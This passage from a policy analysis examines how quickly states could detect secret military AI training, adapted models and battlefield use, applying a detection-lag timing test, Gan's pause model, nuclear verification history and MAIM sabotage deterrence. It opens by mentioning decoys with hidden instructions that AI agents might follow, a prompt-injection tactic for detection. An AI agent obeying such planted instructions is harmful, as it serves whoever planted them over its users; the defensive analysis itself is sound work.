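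Decoys look the most promising for this purpose because they do not depend on the attacker's supplier. For example, a decoy can contain a hidden instruction that a person would ignore but an AI agent might follow. However, a careful state could test its agents against decoys beforehand.

Egan and Nie also want a permanent board with the power to demand evidence after major attacks. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not demand evidence and which the Trump administration dissolved in early 2025. A new board could help establish whether AI was involved, but only after somebody had noticed the attack. None of these measures would reveal a model that a state uses at home to pick targets or read intercepted messages.

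### Estimated lags for training, adaptation and use

The public cases suggest that a rival would learn of the three layers of military AI after very different delays. The ranges below are inferences from a few cases, and they are especially uncertain where a state is determined to conceal a layer.

| Layer | Lag counted from | Little concealment | Determined concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
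| Large training run | Start of training | None, because the site is visible earlier | 1–3 years |
| Adapted model | First version in military hands | 4 months to 1 year | 2–5 years, or longer |
| Use in the field | First use | 2–6 months | Months or years for an attack, possibly never for the AI's part in it |

No hidden large training run has ever come to light, so the estimate of one to three years to detect one is based on a comparison with spying tools. The tools in the earlier table went undetected for a median of four years, and a large training run is harder to hide, so a rival should discover it sooner. But training may take less than a year, so a state could finish before anyone noticed.

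For adapted models, the lower range comes from DeepSeek's four months and TRS's year. Both discoveries depended on the military advertising its purchases and a contractor naming its customers publicly. A secret project would probably stay hidden at least as long as a typical spying tool, since it needs few people and leaves nothing on a rival's computers until somebody uses it. Sable Spear's method went unreported for five years, even though the operation was public.

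The short range for field use is based on GTG-1002, the Russian drone group and Lavender. In the first two cases, the users depended on a company that was watching for misuse, and in the third, insiders talked to journalists. A state that ran its own model and kept its staff quiet would avoid both problems. Its rivals might still discover an intrusion in the usual way, but its use of a model only to analyse intelligence or suggest targets could stay secret for as long as the fact that a state has broken a rival's cipher.

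## How detection lag decides whether an agreement can hold

A detection lag of two years does little harm if a cheater needs five years to gain anything from cheating, but it is far too long if the cheater needs six months. An agreement therefore has to pass a timing test:

D + l < T

The detection lag, D, is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. The response delay, l, is how long the other side then needs to act, and T is how long the cheater needs to gain a decisive position. Suppose inspectors take eight months to find a secret AI project, and the other side takes two more to restart its own research. The response comes after ten months, which is soon enough if the cheater needs twelve months but too late if it needs nine.

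### The test in nuclear arms control

American and Soviet negotiators developed this standard from the 1970s onwards. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each side wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to offset it. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, on these grounds. He told the Senate he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some sign of a meaningful Soviet violation. A similar test, in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), is whether a country has remedies that could reverse the damage in time.

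T was usually long under these treaties. Both sides had so many nuclear weapons that a few extra would have made little difference. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviets were building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in violation of a treaty limiting missile defences. The radar could not have done much to defend Soviet territory, so the United States could safely argue about it for years, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation.

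T is much shorter for a country that wants its first bomb and already has the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, therefore sets deadlines for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's standard detection goals.

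| Material diverted | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The first two goals fail the timing test. A state that diverted metal could finish its bomb parts in an estimated 7–10 days, almost three weeks before the deadline for detecting the diversion. That estimate is realistic, because Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran adds that even a shorter goal would leave no time for diplomacy or for the inspectors to write their report. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that the agency lacks the resources to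 meet its goals at every facility.

Inspections can still deter a state that thinks early detection is reasonably likely. But an older IAEA booklet points out that detection may not worry a state that expects no effective sanctions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures by the strongest inspection systems, although weaker earlier systems missed some major violations. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991.

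Allison and Herzog also explain why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. Producing it usually takes large facilities or releases detectable traces, while a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Catching a violator during production also leaves more time to respond, because the violator still has to build the weapon.

### How a pause in AI research shortens the time available

In Gan's model of a pause, the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, twice its original lag. The follower normally gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and once the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as it catches up.

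During the pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret project that starts later can therefore work faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

A fixed deadline for inspectors can therefore become too long. Suppose the agreement requires them to find any secret project within a year of its start. The follower starts a project one year into the pause, and the inspectors find it ten months later. They have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before they found the project.

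Gan defines the response window, w, as the time in which a discovery is still useful. It equals the catch-up time, T, minus the response delay, l. If the leader could restart its research immediately, w would be 12 months at the start of the pause.

### How likely detection has to be

Nobody can guarantee that inspectors will find a secret project within the response window. Gan therefore asks how likely timely detection must be to make cheating a bad bet. His example gives each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

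| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| It cheats, the other side finds out in time, and both race | 1.0 |
| The other side cheats and it keeps waiting | 0.6 |

Let p be the chance of timely detection. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

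which gives p ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Successful cheating gains a country only 0.7, while getting caught costs it 1.5, so roughly a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough.

In the model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within the response window is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m must satisfy

m ≥ ξ/w

where ξ measures the temptation to cheat and equals ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383 in this example. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. The average can be much longer than the window because the timing is random. About a third of secret projects would come to light in the first year, while others would stay hidden for many years.

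A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. In the model, the agreement works only because governments weigh the odds and decide not to cheat. It offers much less protection against a government that overestimates its ability to hide or places a higher value on success. If successful cheating were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 62.5%.

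Punishment would have the opposite effect. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating merely returns to the race it would have had without an agreement. If sanctions reduced its payoff from 1.0 to zero, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. The threat to respond must also be believable, and in this example it is, because the leader gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But Gan finds that if racing carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait, so better monitoring alone could not deter the follower.

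### When monitoring becomes too expensive

In the example, monitoring that produces m findings per month costs each country 27m. Before that cost, an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings per month. At the start of the pause, that rate would give at most a 49% chance of detecting cheating in time. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

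As the response window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average time to a finding that still deters (months) | Agreement's payoff after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

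The payoff falls to 1.0, no better than racing, 18.9 months into the pause, when the window reaches 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

These figures are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence to guide them, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The effects of changing the assumptions are more informative:

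| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| The other side takes one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The other side takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |
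| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Each month of response delay shortens the agreement by about four months. This is a serious problem because governments argue about evidence before acting on it. Podvig and Woolf describe judgements about compliance as partly political, and ambiguous data can support more than one conclusion. The model leaves out these arguments by assuming that every finding is true and public. In practice, a government that learned of a violation from a spy might hesitate to reveal it.

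Real rivals may be more evenly matched than Gan's leader and follower. A follower that was still six months behind, but had as much computing power as the leader and did not rely on the leader's ideas, could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with it worthwhile at the start.

The model may also be too pessimistic in counting the follower's position as decisive once it overtakes the frozen leader. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of a 36-month pause and the leader restarted only on schedule, the leader would still be first to build an AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could exploit it, for example by disabling the leader's defences.

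### Putting the historical lags into the test

The same formula applies to the lags measured earlier for secret software. If detection is equally likely in every month and takes M months on average, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−w/M). RAND's zero-days stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, or 83 months, so the chance of detection within 12 months is 13%. With an average of one year, it would be 63%.

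| Average detection lag | Chance within 12 months (start of pause) | Within 8.6 months (after one year) | Within 5.7 months (after two years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.9 years, as for RAND's zero-days | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| 5.8 years, consistent with the four-year median in the historical cases | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| 2.6 years | 32% | 24% | 17% |
| 1 year | 63% | 51% | 38% |

With Gan's payoffs, the first two rows fall well short of the 32% needed to deter cheating. At 13%, cheating would be worth about 2.9 on average, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. An average lag of one year would be short enough to deter cheating even two years into the pause, but the countries in his example would never pay for monitoring that good. The best monitoring they would pay for gives an average lag of 18 months. Most of the range estimated earlier for a hidden training run, one to three years,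 would be short enough at the start of the pause, but most of it would be too long after two years.

Zero-day lifetimes are only a rough stand-in for the time it would take to find a secret AI project, and they probably overstate it for a large one. RAND measured the time until a flaw became public, and a rival may have known about it earlier. Inspectors would also be looking for secret AI projects, whereas nobody was looking for those particular flaws. A large project needs a building, chips and staff that inspectors could spot. Assuming a constant rate also slightly understates how many flaws became public early. A quarter were public within 1.5 years, compared with 20% at a constant rate. If the early pace was steady, about 17% became public in the first year instead of 13%.

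The error could be in the opposite direction for a small project. Thousands of people search popular software for flaws, but few outsiders can search a military laboratory, and a team that adapts an existing model on a few chips may leave them nothing to find. Evidence of a violation is also often ambiguous. A researcher who finds a flaw can demonstrate it, while an inspector who finds an undeclared data centre still has to establish what it is being used for. For the timing test, a violation counts as detected only when a government is confident enough to respond.

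The result also depends on when the violation starts. Suppose a cheater has to spend 24 months building a data centre before starting 12 months of secret research. Inspectors then have 36 months to find the project. Even at the slow zero-day rate, their chance of finding it would be 35%, just enough for deterrence in Gan's example. A cheater who diverted existing chips could skip the construction, leaving inspectors only the 12 months of research.

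### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also deter each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable any foreign AI project that threatens to give a rival overwhelming power, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would have much reason to start such a project.

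This kind of deterrence also has to pass the timing test, where l is now the time needed to carry out an effective attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals may not notice a dangerous project in time. They can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no visible sign. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold also worries about false alarms. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence, and attack.

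Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. They also argue that states would have enough time. The most dangerous phase would begin when AI systems could do AI research without human help, and in most projections it lasts months or years before producing a superintelligence.

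If the dangerous phase lasted six months and detection took a year on average, a rival would have a 39% chance of noticing in time. With the 6.9-year average, the chance would be 7%. Spies might do considerably better, because they already know which companies to watch and can start before the dangerous phase begins. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax.

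*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a circular argument in the proposal. States would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they might not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long. Developers could restore a saved copy of their model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. MIRI would instead set limits earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. A violator would then have further to go before gaining a decisive advantage, which would give its rivals more time to respond.

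Better security would make sabotage harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that laboratories would need enough security to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not enough to stop rival states from watching and sabotaging them. A state would also need lasting access to its rival's computers, which AI bug hunting is making harder to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert attacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states not harden their projects that much, and acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

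## Which limits on military AI could be checked

A rule can pass the timing test only if someone can see that a state has broken it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to find out what makes some easier to limit than others. It found that agreement is hardest when the military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used.

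### Two measures of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe's first measure, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether armies deploy the military version in distinctive ways, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Warships are fairly distinguishable because they have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack.

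The second measure, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a drone factory could reveal trade secrets and weaknesses in many other drones, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's aircraft or tanks.

Some of the technologies changed over time, so the study divides them into 29 cases. Counting the cases in which states reached some agreement gives the following result:

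| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few uses | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Many uses | 16 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

The only agreement in the bottom right is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. The other four cases are cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970.

These counts make the pattern look stronger than it is. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, victors imposed three of the 16 agreements on defeated countries, and the study records no negotiations over motor vehicles.

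Space technology is better evidence, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft built to repair satellites could also have wrecked them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. A proposed missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. Once most missiles were in silos, the Americans stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

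The three layers of military AI described earlier differ on these measures:

| Layer | Can an observer tell military from civilian? | How widely used? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training clusters | The building is visible, but its purpose is not | Very widely, often for both purposes on the same chips |
| Adapted models | No, and conversion can take less than a day | Very widely |
| Battlefield uses | The attack is visible, but the AI's part in it usually is not | In a growing range of weapons and headquarters |

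Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to belong in the bottom right of their table, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. That seems too sweeping for training clusters. If a rule limits all large training runs, inspectors need to measure only the size of each run and don't need to know which ones are military, although they may still see secrets while measuring.

### How inspections expose secrets

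Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets a rival could use in a war. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

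The problem also affected negotiations over nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how, in early 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

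An inspector measuring an AI training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and usage records. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose that, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, the inspecting side needs at least 5 to be confident of catching a violation and the inspected side will allow up to 6, so they can agree. New AI tools then extract more from the same data. The inspecting side now needs only 4, but the inspected side worries about what else the tools could infer and will allow only 3, so they can no longer agree. Domestic opponents of the agreement can make this worse by using any remaining doubt to demand more access.

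Daley convincingly describes what could happen but does not measure either effect. If the inspected side had still allowed 6, the new tools would have doubled the room for agreement. Daley proposes designing monitoring that can reveal very little beyond whether a state broke the rule, and letting the inspected side check what the monitors collected.

### Four kinds of rule

The table compares four possible rules. The lags are rough estimates based on the ranges given earlier, except the one for declared sites, which assumes that both sides have installed a working system for recording what the chips do.

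| Rule | What inspectors must see | Likely lag | Remedy | Could it pass the timing test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare large training runs | Records from declared sites, and any undeclared sites | Days or weeks at declared sites, 1–3 years at hidden ones | Stop the run or resume competing | Yes at declared sites, sometimes at hidden ones |
| Limit computing power | Chips, buildings and power supplies | Little or none if construction is open, 1–3 years if hidden | Remove the chips or switch them off | Yes for large sites |
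| Ban a capability, such as autonomous cyber attack | What a secret model can do | 2–5 years or longer, unless an attack reveals it | Strengthen defences | Rarely |
| Require human control of military decisions | Who or what made each decision | Months or years, possibly never | Protest or impose sanctions afterwards | No |

#### Declared training runs

Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China announce every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Each gets some warning of what the other is doing, and neither has to stop developing AI.

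Harack and colleagues describe how a state could prove that a declared run followed the rules without handing over its model:

1. During training, equipment in the data centre computes short fingerprints of the data and code, and the state gives these to the other side. A fingerprint does not reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different one.
2. The state later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
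3. A program there confirms that the data matches the fingerprints and tests whether the run followed the rules.
4. The other side receives only the result.

The program might need to check only a random sample of the records, chosen after the state has handed over the fingerprints. If it checks 1% of them and the state broke the rules in 300 records, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the state broke the rules in only one record, the chance is 1%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a long training run than a single misuse of a finished model.

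This system monitors only the chips connected to it. A state could declare one site honestly and secretly train a second model at another. Inspectors who found the second site only after training had finished might be too late, especially once a pause had lasted a year or two.

#### Limits on computing power

A limit on chips or data centres is the easiest of the four rules to check in time, because a violator has to obtain and house the chips before training anything. Removing the chips is also a practical remedy, because inspectors can see whether they are gone.

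Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is the main weakness of limits based on it. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

#### Bans on a capability

A state can demonstrate that its model is able to break into computers, but it is far harder to prove that it has no such model anywhere. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements to limit the creation of cyber weapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret and victims often cannot tell who attacked them.

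The rule would also have to allow for defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. If inspectors found a banned model, they could watch the state delete it but could not confirm that the state had kept no copy.

#### Rules on use

Inspecting a weapon to check whether it is under human control would expose details of its design, and the owner could install different software the next day. Harack and colleagues rate agreements regulating AI-enabled weapons as very slightly verifiable now, and think verification would still be limited after five years of serious effort.

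One proposal is for weapons to keep logs. Each side would send the other digital fingerprints of its logs every day or week, then open the logs to a neutral examiner later, perhaps after a war. The fingerprints would stop a government from rewriting the record after an embarrassing strike. But the logs might show only that an officer pressed "approve", and an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may not be exercising much control.

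Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot limit a technology, they limit behaviour instead and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. This works best for rules about effects. Outsiders can see when a ban on attacking hospitals or power grids is broken, even if they cannot immediately tell who broke it. A rule requiring human control is harder to check because the way a military reached its decision may leave no visible trace, so the rule rests mostly on trust or on the fear that an insider will eventually talk.

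### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents when President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Both governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed. According to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the dialogue will cover AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

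The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as giving few details. The published passages on AI do not limit any system or provide for any checking.

The reported understanding on human control is more ambitious but has less written support. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was broader, saying that the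 two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

The scope of the understanding is unclear. Bessent referred to "any" military decisions, while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says it applies to major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve could comply with either version. The understanding may still influence how the two militaries write their rules, but neither government has announced a way to check whether the other is following it.

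### Finding violations sooner

Protecting whistleblowers is one of the few measures that could help check compliance with all four rules, because an insider may know about a secret model or an ignored order that no satellite could reveal. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum and rewards for whistleblowers. An agreement could support these measures by forbidding governments from punishing people who report to an international body.

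The leak formula suggests that this would help but might not be enough alone. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 1-in-4,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 12%. Each person would have to be about three times as likely to talk for the chance to reach the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's example. Governments that treat whistleblowers as traitors would also be unlikely to honour such a promise when it mattered.

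States can also promise not to obstruct a rival's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, known as national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this in 1972, and also agreed not to use deliberate concealment to impede such monitoring. A version for AI could forbid states from disguising data centres or hiding their cooling equipment. It would do little to reveal adapted models, and no government is likely to promise to leave foreign hackers in its networks.

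Challenge inspections let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that newer nuclear agreements make it much easier for inspectors to investigate a suspect site. Speed would matter even more for AI, because a state could copy and delete a model within hours. It could hardly remove 10,000 chips and their cooling plant overnight, so inspectors who arrived within a few days would probably find the hardware, even if they could no longer establish what it had trained.

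If a site had the recording equipment, records made during training would show inspectors what its chips had been doing. Missing records at a declared site would themselves be evidence of a violation, so the other side could respond without first proving what the unrecorded run was for.

### Making a delay less dangerous

An agreement can also give inspectors more time by slowing the growth in chips and the spread of new algorithms. A secret project then takes longer to catch up, so finding it a year late does less harm.

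Better defences reduce what a country gains by cheating. If a country can repair its software quickly and keep its power grid running after an attack, a rival's secret hacking model is less decisive. Harack and colleagues note that the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. This is a reason to invest in defence, but not to rely on trust, because the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

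Early warning helps even when no rule forbids the activity. Under Daley's proposal, each side would know that the other was starting a large training run and could prepare for the result. But the proposal appeals only to states that do not expect a small lead to become permanent, because a leader that expected to win outright would gain little from announcing its plans.

### Does the nuclear precedent apply?

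Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules on large training runs. With enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements overcame. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

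Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will.

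The early nuclear inspection systems also show the danger of this approach, because they concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Those secret programmes were discovered or abandoned before any produced a bomb, which left time to strengthen the inspections. An AI agreement that left only a few months to respond might not survive a similar mistake.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres than about weapons. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion deserves some weight because they assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and rapid progress in algorithms.

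Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests a reply to both. States accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's armed forces. AI chips may soon be involved in almost everything a military does, so inspecting them could reveal much more. The fingerprint system would reduce this problem by giving the other side only a yes or no, but nobody has shown that it could withstand a determined intelligence service. Harack and colleagues themselves list resistance to extremely sophisticated cyber attacks as a subject for further research.

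They estimate that serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checking could start. Governments that waited for a crisis before building the system would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants until it was ready.
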